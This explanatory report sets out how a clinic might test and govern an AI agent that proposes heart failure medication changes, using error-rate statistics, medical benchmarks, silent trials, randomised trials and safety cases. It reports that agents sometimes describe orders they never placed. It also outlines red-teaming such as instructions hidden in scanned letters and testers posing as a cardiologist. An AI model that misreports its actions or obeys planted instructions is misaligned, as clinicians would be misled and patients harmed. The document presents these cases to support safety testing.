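1. **List the harms by severity.** Serious errors are those likely to put a patient in hospital or cause lasting injury. Moderate ones cause dizziness or an extra visit, and minor ones a few days' delay. Failures to act belong on the same list, since a patient left on too little furosemide can end up in hospital with fluid in the lungs.
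2. **Find the error rate of current care.** Two cardiologists review 1,000 past decisions made without the agent, including decisions to leave a dose alone. Suppose they find eight serious errors, or 0.8 percent.
3. **Choose a margin.** The clinic decides that serious errors may reach patients at no more than half that rate, 0.4 percent. Eight errors are a weak basis for an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.6 percent. A faulty agent can also repeat one mistake across every similar patient before anyone notices.
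4. **Allow for review.** Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of the agent's serious errors and turn 0.1 percent of its other proposals into serious errors. By the formula for errors remaining after review, the agent itself may then make serious errors in up to 0.75 percent of cases.

The last step depends on a catch rate that the clinic knows only roughly. If the clinic measured the 60 percent rate on 50 planted errors, the true rate could be as low as 46 percent, which would lower the agent's limit to about 0.56 percent. At A3, with no reviewer, the limit is 0.4 percent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, and the clinic can use this calculation to decide by how much.

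ARPA-H's 3 percent limit on serious errors would be far too loose here, because applying it to each dose increase would allow almost 15 serious errors a month.

The choice of comparator can matter more than the margin. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of their cases, compared with 24.6 percent for the worst AI system they tested. This is a good argument against demanding near-perfection where the alternative is no care. But heart failure patients at the invented clinic do get care, often late, so doing nothing would be too easy a standard. The fair comparison is with what happens to patients while they wait.

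Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians answer the benchmark's cases, which is closer to what the clinic needs. Physicians with access to AI outscored those without it, but scored lower than many AI systems working alone. The scoring may be hard on physicians, who lose points for leaving out advice they didn't think belonged in a written reply.

### The rule of three

Once the clinic has a target, it needs to know how many test cases would show that the agent meets it. Suppose the agent makes serious errors at a rate p and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no serious error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the clinic looks for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

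(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The bound is not an estimate of the error rate. A perfect agent would complete 250 cases without a serious error, but an agent that makes a serious error in 1 percent of cases would also do so about 8 percent of the time. At 500 dose increases a month, the clinic would need five years to collect 30,000 cases.

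To show that the agent meets the limit of 0.4 percent at A3, the clinic needs 750 cases without a serious error. Even a very good agent, with a true rate of 0.1 percent, a quarter of the limit, has only a 47 percent chance of passing this test.

The clinic can instead plan a larger test that tolerates a few serious errors. With one error the bound is about 4.7/n, with two it is 6.3/n, and with five it is 10.5/n. About 2,630 cases with no more than five serious errors would also show a rate below 0.4 percent, and the same good agent would pass about 95 percent of the time. The clinic has to fix the number of cases beforehand. If it keeps adding cases until the bound looks acceptable, the bound no longer has 95 percent confidence.

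### When the rule of three misleads

The cases must be independent, and often they aren't. NOHARM has 1,100 items, made up of 100 cases plus ten variants of each. If the items were independent, a clean run would show a bound of 0.27 percent, but Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results within a case. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per case, here 11, and ρ is the correlation. The 1,100 items then count as only about 116 to 183 independent cases, and a clean run would show a bound of 1.6 to 2.6 percent. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. The invented clinic would have the same problem if its 1,250 dose changes came from 150 patients.

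Someone also has to notice the failures. A patient who collapses may go to a different hospital, and the clinic may never hear about it. If reviewers would recognise only 60 percent of serious errors, finding none in 1,250 cases supports an upper bound of 0.4 percent on the serious error rate, instead of 0.24 percent.

The bound is also much weaker for small groups of patients. If 50 of the 1,250 cases involve advanced kidney disease, finding no errors shows only that the error rate in that group is below about 6 percent. The clinic could include more of these patients in the test, or keep them at A2.

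Model updates are probably the most awkward problem, because the bound applies only to the version that the clinic tested. If the vendor changes the model every three months, the clinic sees 1,500 dose increases per version and can never show a rate below 0.2 percent from live cases alone. The clinic can ask the vendor to freeze the version, or rerun a stored set of cases after each update. If the new version behaves almost identically, the old evidence should still count, but how much is a matter of judgement.

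### Why agreement with a physician is a weak yardstick

All of this assumes the clinic can tell when the agent has made a serious error. Many evaluations count how often the AI agrees with a physician, but physicians also disagree with each other.

An agent's rate of agreement with cardiologists does not show whether it is safe. Suppose two good cardiologists choose the same furosemide dose for 85 percent of patients. An agent as good as they are might also agree with each of them about 85 percent of the time, but so might a much worse agent that matches them on the easy patients and makes dangerous choices for some of the others. The clinic is looking for serious errors in 0.4 percent of cases, and the agreement rate would not distinguish those errors from the 15 percent of cases where competent cardiologists differ. An agent that matched one cardiologist 98 percent of the time would be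 no more reassuring, since it may have learned that person's habits, including the bad ones.

Physicians disagree even on narrower questions. To test their grading software, Wu and colleagues had three physicians label whether answers covered particular actions. The physicians' agreement with each other averaged 0.784 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The software's agreement with the physicians was slightly higher, at 0.804. Mistakes in the answer key can also distort reliability results. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. An agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

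Alternatively, a panel can rate many possible actions instead of naming one correct answer. For NOHARM, 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9 for how far the benefit outweighed the harm, with three physicians rating each action. They could also mark actions as equivalent. A panel for the invented clinic might accept both 60 and 80 mg of furosemide for the woman with swollen ankles and rate 160 mg as dangerous. Wu and colleagues counted harm as severe only if all three raters did. This stops one alarmist rater from getting harm counted as severe, but some truly severe errors will have counted as moderate.

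The clinic could also show a panel the agent's dose and a clinician's dose for the same patient, without saying which is which. This seems the best choice for serious errors, because the panel judges the agent and current care by the same standard, so any excess leniency applies to both.

Two other measures depend less on opinion. Software can check for clear violations, such as raising the spironolactone dose when potassium is 5.6, but only if someone has written the rule. The clinic can also track patient outcomes, such as potassium a week later and unplanned hospital stays. But people with heart failure can get worse even on the right dose, so outcomes mean little without a comparison group, which usually requires a clinical trial.

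### What medical agent benchmarks show

Before running its own tests, the clinic can look at public benchmarks. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports new results for 22 models on several of these benchmarks. The table combines them with Chen and colleagues' results on MedAgentBench and Wu and colleagues' results on NOHARM.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Best result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
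| MedAgentBench | 300 mostly short jobs in a test record system | 98% of tasks | Long tasks and repeated runs |
| PhysicianBench | 100 long tasks from specialist consultations | 62% of tasks (Claude Fable 5.1) | Conversation with patients |
| CHI-Bench | 75 cases of insurance approval and care management | 25.3% of tasks (Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1) | Health systems outside the US |
| HealthBench Professional | Replies to 525 clinicians' queries | 60.5 out of 100 on heart and circulation cases (GPT-6 Astra) | Any action in a record |
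| NOHARM | Written advice on 100 consultations and their variants | Potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases | Chart review and follow-up questions |

Top scores on MedAgentBench are now close to 100 percent, so it can measure little further improvement. The best model in the original test completed 69.67 percent of tasks. Chen and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to 91 percent with better tools and instructions, and to 98 percent by adding notes on its earlier failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.3 percent, according to R&D World. *Medmarks* (2026) explains that agents get only one attempt at each task, so these scores don't measure consistency.

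Some of the failures in MedAgentBench came from unclear instructions. One task was to replace a patient's potassium if it was low and to "pair this order" with a blood test the next morning. The agent ordered the test even when potassium was normal, and Chen and colleagues concede that a person might have done the same. The agent learned the intended reading from the notes, and the remaining test tasks came from the same ten templates, so the 98 percent partly reflects familiarity with the test.

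PhysicianBench is harder, and the best score on it rose from 46 to 62 percent in about six months. *InclusionMed* ran each model on it only once, so there is no newer figure for success in all three runs. When Liu and colleagues examined failed actions, they often found that the agent had written the right plan in its note but never placed the order. The heart failure agent might write that a blood test is planned for Friday without booking it, and a clinician who read only the note would think the test was booked.

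An agent can also reach the right answer through an unsound investigation. Scale Labs tested 16 systems on CliniCARE-Bench, which logs every search, calculation and citation. The best system was right 76.1 percent of the time. When right answers counted only if the investigation was also sound, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed. The systems also too often gave an answer when they should have abstained.

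The original HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, no longer separates models well, and *InclusionMed* dropped it for that reason. Its scores also depend heavily on which model does the grading. *MeditronFO* (2026) had two graders score the same model, and one grader's score was 11.6 points higher than the other's on the hardest questions and 6.4 points lower on another part of the test. A clinic shouldn't read much into a gap of a few points between two vendors' scores if the vendors used different graders.

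HealthBench introduced a worst-case measure, the lowest score among several answers to the same question. This is closer than the average to what a clinic should worry about. *InclusionMed* collected eight answers to each HealthBench Professional query but reports only their average, although it could have reported the lowest score from the same data.

NOHARM comes closest to measuring harm, but Wu and colleagues warn that its figures are not rates of real events. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, where the AI left out something the patient needed. That share may be too high, because the grading software often counted advice as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. But in *IatroBench* (2026), all six models also scored worse for harm by omission than for harm by wrong advice, although one of the six, Claude Opus, also did the grading. A benchmark that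 penalises only wrong actions would make an agent look safe even if it often omitted care that patients needed.

Only seven of the 1,034 tasks in *InclusionMed*'s collection are mainly about follow-up and monitoring, which is most of what the invented clinic's heart failure agent does. The benchmarks are also too small to show that an agent meets the clinic's target. Even a perfect score on all 300 MedAgentBench tasks would show only that the error rate is below 1 percent, and only if the tasks were independent. They are not, because they consist of 30 versions of each of ten templates.

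## Testing in simulation, in the background and in clinical trials

A good benchmark score is a reason to start testing an agent on the clinic's own patients. The invented clinic runs six tests, ordered by how much harm a failure could cause. The first three can't affect any patient. A silent trial runs the agent on live cases without using its outputs in care. Only the last two tests change anyone's medicines.

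| Test | The agent passes if | Work stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | It makes at most two serious errors in 1,000 past dose decisions | The rule layer passes an order that a written rule forbids |
| Simulated patients and records | It places the right orders for 95 of 100 patients in all five runs | It misses an emergency in any run |
| Adversarial testing | Outside testers find no new serious failure in two weeks | An order reaches the pharmacy without a clinician's approval |
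| Silent trial | It makes at most five serious errors in 1,400 live proposals | It makes more serious errors than the clinicians did on the same patients |
| Early use, every action approved | In 100 patients, reviewers catch 60 percent of planted errors and finish within their daily hour | An agent's order that a clinician approved puts a patient in hospital |
| Randomised trial | Fewer patients die or need an unplanned hospital stay, with no rise in dangerous potassium results | An independent board sees clear excess harm |

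An agent that misses a pass mark goes back to its developer. A result in the last column halts the work until someone finds the cause, however good the other results are. This clinic used its own judgement to set the numbers, based on its limit of 0.75 percent for the agent's serious errors on dose increases. The clinic should write the numbers down before testing starts, because after months of work people find it easy to explain away a near miss.

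### Recorded cases and simulated patients

To test the agent on a recorded case, the clinic gives it a patient's record as it stood just before a past decision and asks for a dose. The test costs little, can include rare cases, and is easy to repeat after every update. But the clinic has to cut the record off before the decision appears in it. If the agent can read a later note that says "furosemide raised to 80 mg", it can copy the answer.

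Navarese et al. ran hundreds of recorded cases through their assistant before their heart failure trial. A cardiologist reviewed each recommendation, and where the assistant went wrong, the team changed its prompts, searches or safety thresholds and tried again. They stopped when the cardiologists in charge judged it consistently safe. This is a sensible way to develop an assistant, but it is a weak test because a system usually does better on the cases used to correct it than on new ones. The invented clinic should therefore keep its 1,000 test cases away from the developer.

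A recorded case also can't answer questions. If nobody asked the patient about ibuprofen at the time, the agent can't find out now.

In a simulation, an actor or a language model plays the patient and answers the agent's questions. The agent's orders go into a copy of the record system, which returns made-up results. The clinic can then test a whole sequence of steps, for example whether the agent, a week after raising the furosemide dose, notices that potassium has fallen. The clinic should score the orders in the record rather than the agent's note, because agents sometimes describe orders they never placed.

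Google tested AMIE, the research system behind g-AMIE, in this way. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, specialists compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit scenarios and judged its management reasoning no worse than the physicians'.

Simulated scenarios tend to be tidier than real visits. When AMIE later interviewed real patients, two had to leave the study because they wanted to talk about something other than the reason for the visit listed in their chart. The study in Google Research's *SymptomAI* addressed this gap by having 13,917 volunteers each talk to one of five experimental agents.

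### Trying to make the agent fail

In adversarial testing, people who didn't build the agent look for ways to break it. They might hide an instruction in a scanned letter, pose as a cardiologist in the chat, give the agent two patients with the same name, or cut the link to the laboratory halfway through a task. They should also test the approval screen, for instance by double-clicking or leaving a proposal open overnight.

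If testers make the system fail even once, they have proved that a weakness exists. The failure is little evidence of how often the weakness would matter, because testers choose cases for being difficult. If they find nothing, they may just have run out of ideas. The clinic's stopping rule therefore concerns the one failure that its software is supposed to make impossible, an order that goes out without approval.

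### Silent trials

For three months, the agent reads live records and writes its proposals to a log that the treating clinicians can't see. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list shadow trial and shadow evaluation among the names for this. They describe the lack of local evidence of performance, equity and safety as a major problem in bringing medical AI into use. Kaiser Permanente plans to run ADVOCATE's heart failure agents in shadow mode, according to ARPA-H.

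Local evidence matters because live data are messier than archived data. Results from an outside laboratory may arrive two days late, or half the home scales may stop sending readings over a holiday. Testing in the background also shows the clinic how many proposals would be waiting on a Monday morning.

A blinded panel then has to judge the proposals. Many silent trials seem to omit this step or do too little of it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that papers overwhelmingly reported technical scores, while far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true for the patients, and that they included relatively little about how people would work with the system. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that there are no clear guidelines for such trials. If a vendor says it has completed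 a silent trial, the hospital should ask who checked the system's outputs and how.

Silent trials suit prediction tools better than agents. A tool that flags strokes on scans gives its whole output in one step. The heart failure agent would ask the woman with swollen ankles about her breathing and then book a blood test, but in a silent trial it gets no answer and no test result. If her clinician raises the furosemide on Tuesday, the record from Wednesday onwards reflects that choice, whatever the agent proposed. The clinic can score each proposal the agent makes from the real record, but it can't test a month-long plan this way. It also can't learn whether reviewers would catch the agent's mistakes.

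Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because the agent may detect something dangerous that everyone else has missed, such as a potassium of 6.2 mmol/L. Somebody has to read the log every day and pass on such findings, even though this means the agent slightly influences care.

An AI that grades or supervises the agent needs the same testing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests running AI graders in the background on real cases before their verdicts influence care.

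### Early use with every action approved

The agent is now tested in small studies with patients, and a clinician approves everything it does. *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022), known as DECIDE-AI, describes these studies as a way to check real performance and safety, and to see how people use the system, before anyone pays for a large trial.

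*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a cautious study. The AI, AMIE, interviewed 100 adults by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic, and told them about possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched every chat live and had to step in if someone was at risk of harm, if the AI caused serious distress, or if the patient asked to stop. After ten patients, the team paused to read all the transcripts.

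The supervisors stopped no chats, though the true rate of stopped chats could be as high as about 3 percent. They spoke up three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its first choice was right in 56 percent. Raters who didn't know the source judged AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans to be similar to the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The two weren't compared on equal terms, because the clinicians could examine the patient and many had already read AMIE's list.

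The most useful finding for the invented clinic may be that, in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. The study had no comparison group, and it excluded people who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or had only a phone.

The heart failure assistant that Navarese et al. tested went further by proposing medicines. A cardiologist who was not in the room reviewed every recommendation and issued every prescription. The assistant held back dose increases and called for a clinician when there were warning signs such as fainting, chest pain or high potassium. In *REPLY*, a letter answering critics, Navarese (2026) reported that the cardiologist agreed with the assistant 100 percent of the time early in the trial and 93.4 percent at the end. The few disagreements were mostly about too much caution,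 for example over borderline potassium.

These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. The cardiologist saw the recommendation before deciding, so 100 percent agreement could result from either a perfect assistant or an inattentive cardiologist. The trial also excluded patients with advanced kidney disease, who are among the most likely to be harmed by a wrong dose.

This is why the invented clinic deliberately inserts errors during early use. It starts with ten patients and pauses to read everything before adding the other 90. Even if all goes well, the clinic won't know whether the agent helped them, because many people join a heart failure programme just after a crisis and would have improved anyway.

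### Two large randomised trials

Randomisation deals with that problem, because patients in both groups would have improved anyway. The largest example here is the Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI-supported reading found more cancers with less work. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026) randomly assigned the trial's 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and also helped them spot cancers.

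Some cancers found at screening would never have caused trouble, so the main outcome was interval cancers, which come to light between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided beforehand that AI would count as no worse if the data ruled out an increase of 20 percent or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that standard. Radiologists with AI also found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and gave no more false alarms.

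Even with so many women, the main result depends on few events, about 82 interval cancers against 93, calculated from the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial compared AI-supported screening with double reading in one country, so the result may not apply where one radiologist reads each scan. Reading a scan is also a single decision that later events can confirm or refute, which makes it much easier to test than months of dose changes.

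A tool tested at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, is closer to a language-model agent. The tool, AI Consult, checks the notes that clinical officers type during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor to consult. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda reported on nearly 40,000 visits and found that officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that all the surveyed officers who used the tool thought it improved their care.

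Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better when clinicians had AI support. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. Failure included persistent symptoms and needing emergency care. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls. Both the unadjusted and adjusted differences could be due to chance.

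The trial could have reliably detected a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 percent, but not a smaller change. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Rare benefits can also be too few to noticeably change an average. For example, one officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Other limits are the short follow-up and the setting, a private urban network that already audited its care closely.

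### Measuring the clinician and agent together

The Penda trial shows that testing the AI alone isn't enough, because patients' care also depends on how officers act on its advice. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 91.8 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in the rest. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in 28.4 percent.

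Patient outcomes matter for a similar reason. Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial found no clear effect on treatment failure. Since reviewers judge errors from the notes, better notes could account for some of the fall in errors in the earlier study. The trial's result doesn't rule out a benefit from better decisions, though, because most of its patients had infections or fevers and many would have recovered even after a poor decision.

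*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that are easy to attribute to the AI, which often matter less to patients, and outcomes such as death, which have many other causes. DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy*, used an intermediate outcome, a score of how well patients were treated. They randomised 122 patients at 21 US sites to usual care or to software that used home readings to send clinicians dosing recommendations every two weeks. After 90 days, the score had risen by 1.72 points with the software and 0.44 without it. The score is better evidence than agreement with a cardiologist because earlier trials showed that the heart failure medicines help, but it could rise even while more patients were getting dangerous potassium results.

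Heart failure is a good disease for an outcome trial because bad outcomes are common. Navarese et al. cite a 23 percent risk of death or readmission in the six months after a hospital stay. If the agent lowered such a risk from 20 to 15 percent, a trial with about 900 patients in each group would probably detect the difference. The invented clinic is too small for such a trial and would have to join others. They should randomise whole clinics or clinicians instead of patients, because a cardiologist who reviews the agent's proposals may then treat control patients differently. Randomising this way requires more patients.

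The clinics must also decide what to compare the agent with. In a letter, Navarese defends the assistant group's more frequent visits as part of the intervention, which is reasonable for a hospital buying the agent and the extra visits together. But a clinic that could pay a nurse to phone patients every two weeks needs a third trial group that gets the calls without the agent.

More evidence is expected from two studies. A registry summary on Syfrah describes a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham in which a language model suggests heart failure medicines to cardiologists before visits. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a study of conversational AI with the US company Included Health.

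### What a report on an agent should contain

DECIDE-AI covers the early studies, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues (2020) developed CONSORT-AI as an extension of the general CONSORT checklist, alongside SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols. Researchers following CONSORT-AI should report the version of the algorithm, how people used its output, and an analysis of its errors. Newer guidelines for language models include *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025) and *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026).

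CONSORT-AI dates from before clinics had agents that could prepare orders. A trial of the heart failure agent should therefore also report:

- **Version:** the model, prompts, rules and tools, with the date of every change.
- **Permissions:** the level from A0 to A4 for each action, and any change during the trial.
- **Overrides:** how often clinicians changed or refused a proposal, and how often a blinded panel thought they were right.
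- **Abstentions:** how often the agent declined to propose anything.
- **Escalations:** how many cases it handed over, why, and how long the patient waited for a reply.

Reporting an agent's errors without its abstentions is probably the easiest way to mislead readers. An agent with 10 errors in 1,000 proposals looks much less useful if it declined to make proposals for the 400 hardest patients.

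### Models that change before the trial ends

Critics of trials can point out that the results describe models no longer in use. The Penda trial tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results appeared in mid-2026. Navarese et al. used the older GPT-4. The AMIE team switched to a smaller model during its study, after 50 patients, because responses were slow. Agweyu and colleagues accept the point and call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

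The objection is right that a disappointing result for an old model is weak evidence of what a new one could do, but a good result wouldn't show that the new one is safe either, so the clinic still needs the trial. Much of what these trials measured also depended little on the model. A better model won't help a clinician who has no time to open the transcript, and Penda's officers would still have to decide whether to act on a red alert.

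Trials can also be faster than critics suggest. Penda's trial enrolled its patients in less than three months, and most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis and publication. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran entirely online in about six months. The Swedish trial had to be slow because an interval cancer can take two years to appear, but a trial that measures hospital readmissions for heart failure can be quicker because patients return within weeks or months.

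The invented clinic could freeze the agent for a six-month trial, but it would have to leave known faults in place, and the vendor may withdraw the old model anyway. A better plan is to allow updates under rules set in advance. Each new version would have to pass the recorded cases, the simulated patients and a short silent trial before it reached anyone in the study. The report would give results by version as well as overall, though no single version would have enough patients for a firm conclusion about hospital stays. The trial would measure the effect of running an agent that changes under these checks, which is what the clinic would be buying.

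## Putting the evidence into a safety case

After these tests, the invented clinic has error rates from the silent trial, a catch rate from planted errors and figures on hospital stays. It still has to decide whether these results justify letting the agent raise a patient's dose. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision. It makes a claim about a stated use, breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and lists the risks that remain. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted it.

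People often skip the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the agent made four serious errors in its 1,400 proposals during the silent trial. For this to support the claim that the agent rarely proposes a dangerous dose, the panel must have been able to recognise serious errors, the trial's patients must resemble those the agent will treat, and the model must not have changed since. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for giving no argument to connect its evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

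### Who writes it, who challenges it and who signs

England divides the work between two national standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. The manufacturer keeps a hazard log and writes a clinical safety case report, and the hospital then assesses the risks in its own setting. Both standards require a clinical safety officer, who must currently be a registered health or care professional. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says the officer reviews the risks and gives clinical sign-off. "Top Management" must also approve the manufacturer's documents, according to 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0129?*. For some suppliers, a national Clinical Safety Group issues an authority to release the product, as NHS England's *Clinical Safety* explains.

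The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England says that care bodies must "have regard to" them, although officials often call them mandatory. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind care organisations and software suppliers more strictly. Focus groups in 2025 found no suitable replacement for the standards, but they named AI as a critical gap and thought compliance checks were too weak. NHS England set 11 September 2026 as the closing date for its consultation on revising the standards.

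The English standards also give hospitals access to the manufacturer's reasoning. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that a manufacturer can keep its ISO 14971 documents private, apart from the remaining risks, but must share its DCB0129 report. A clinic in the United States can't rely on an English standard, so it should require the same access in its contract.

In the invented clinic, the developer writes the part of the safety case about the model, and the cardiologist who set the dose limits writes the part about local use. A physician and a safety engineer from another hospital try to find faults in both parts, and the medical director signs the safety case. The manager who promised savings from the agent does not write, review or sign any of it.

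### From hazard to harm

Under ISO 14971, the medical device risk standard, the manufacturer must trace how a hazard could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. For example, the agent might rely on an old potassium result (the hazard). A patient whose potassium is already low might then take a double dose of furosemide (the hazardous situation) and develop an abnormal heart rhythm (the harm).

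Suppose an old result gets through in one of every 200 proposals, and one in 50 of those patients has dangerously low potassium. The hazardous situation then arises about once in 10,000 proposals, or once every 20 months at 500 proposals a month. At first these numbers would be little better than guesses, and the safety team should note that in the hazard log.

The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The first is to design the hazard out, for instance by giving the agent no tool that can send a prescription. Next come protective measures in the product, such as a rule that blocks an order without a recent potassium result. Warnings and training come last. Software can force an order to wait for a clinician, but whether the clinician notices an error depends mostly on warnings and training. The manufacturer must also verify that each control, including the clinician's review, is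 in place and works.

### York's methods for machine learning

The University of York's AMLAS method helps developers build the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable patterns of argument and a process for producing the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians, and reports that the process has six stages and results in 34 pieces of safety evidence. 8fold Governance's *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that the NHS has pointed to AMLAS as a reference for AI.

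AMLAS only partly fits the heart failure agent. As *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, it covers offline supervised learning, in which a developer trains a model on labelled examples before release. It would suit a small classifier that detects mentions of chest pain in patients' messages. But the agent's language model usually comes from another company, so neither the clinic nor the agent's developer can inspect most of its training data. SACE, York's separate guidance for whole autonomous systems, is a better starting point. Developers using it begin with the setting and the dangerous situations that could arise there, and they also consider what the system will do if it leaves that setting.

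### The autonomy safety case

Liu and Liu propose an "autonomy safety case" in the same November article that sets out levels A0 to A4. The safety case ties the agent's authority to evidence from the particular deployment and to the risks that remain. If the conditions for a permission are not met, the hospital withholds, lowers or suspends it. Good results from another hospital would therefore not be enough to justify the agent's authority at the invented clinic.

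Their companion paper, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026), covers care that continues for weeks. In one example, a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, is travelling when a clotting test is due. The agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task might remove the only reminder, leaving nobody responsible for the test.

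They want the safety case to cover four areas:

- what the agent may do, and when it loses that authority
- a record of its actions and of duties still open
- who supervises it, and how they can rescue a patient
- evidence that the hospital keeps collecting as patients, models and workflows change

The developer supplies evidence about each version, and the health system is responsible for the safety case for its own deployment. A duty such as repeating a blood test stays open, with a deadline and a named owner, until someone verifies that it is done or an authorised person cancels it and gives a clinical reason.

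This approach suits heart failure because the chance to correct a mistake varies from day to day. If the agent raises furosemide on a Tuesday, the clinic has several working days to test the patient's blood, but if it makes the same change for the same patient on the Friday before Christmas, the clinic may have none. In the second case, Liu and Liu would have software outside the agent suspend the agent's permission until a clinician renews it. Their framework is conceptual, and they warn that it could produce too many escalations or lead clinicians to approve out of habit.

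### A short case for raising furosemide

The clinic keeps dose increases at A2, and its claim reads:

> From January to June 2027, the agent may prepare orders at this clinic to raise furosemide from 40 to 80 mg a day for three days, for enrolled adults without advanced kidney disease. A named clinician must approve each order. Serious errors will reach patients in no more than 0.4 percent of cases, half the estimated rate in current care.

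The argument depends on the limits the clinic worked out when it set its reliability target. The agent may propose a serious error in at most 0.75 percent of cases, provided that reviewers catch at least 60 percent of those errors and rarely add serious errors of their own.

An outside reviewer would soon notice that the claim is about furosemide, but the silent trial covered every kind of dose increase. If only 400 of the 1,400 proposals were for furosemide, the clinic would need to find no serious errors among those 400 to show a serious-error rate below 0.75 percent for this drug.

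The argument also depends on controls for particular hazards. The numbers in the table are the clinic's own choices:

| Hazard | Control | Evidence required | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The potassium result is old or belongs to another patient | The rule layer blocks the order unless the patient's own blood was drawn within 14 days | 300 test records with old, undated or swapped results | One order passes |
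| The weight gain is false | The scale sends readings directly, and the patient repeats the weighing | Tests with mixed units and false readings | One unit error leads to an order |
| The patient stays on 80 mg after day three | The order expires, and a nurse calls on day four | Calls to the first 100 patients | More than two patients are still taking 80 mg on day five |
| The increase lowers potassium or injures the kidneys | Blood test on day three, with a named clinician responsible for the result | Test and review dates for the first 100 patients | More than five patients have no reviewed result by day five |
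| Several small increases add up | The software allows one increase in 14 days | Simulated patients followed for eight weeks | A second increase gets past the limit |
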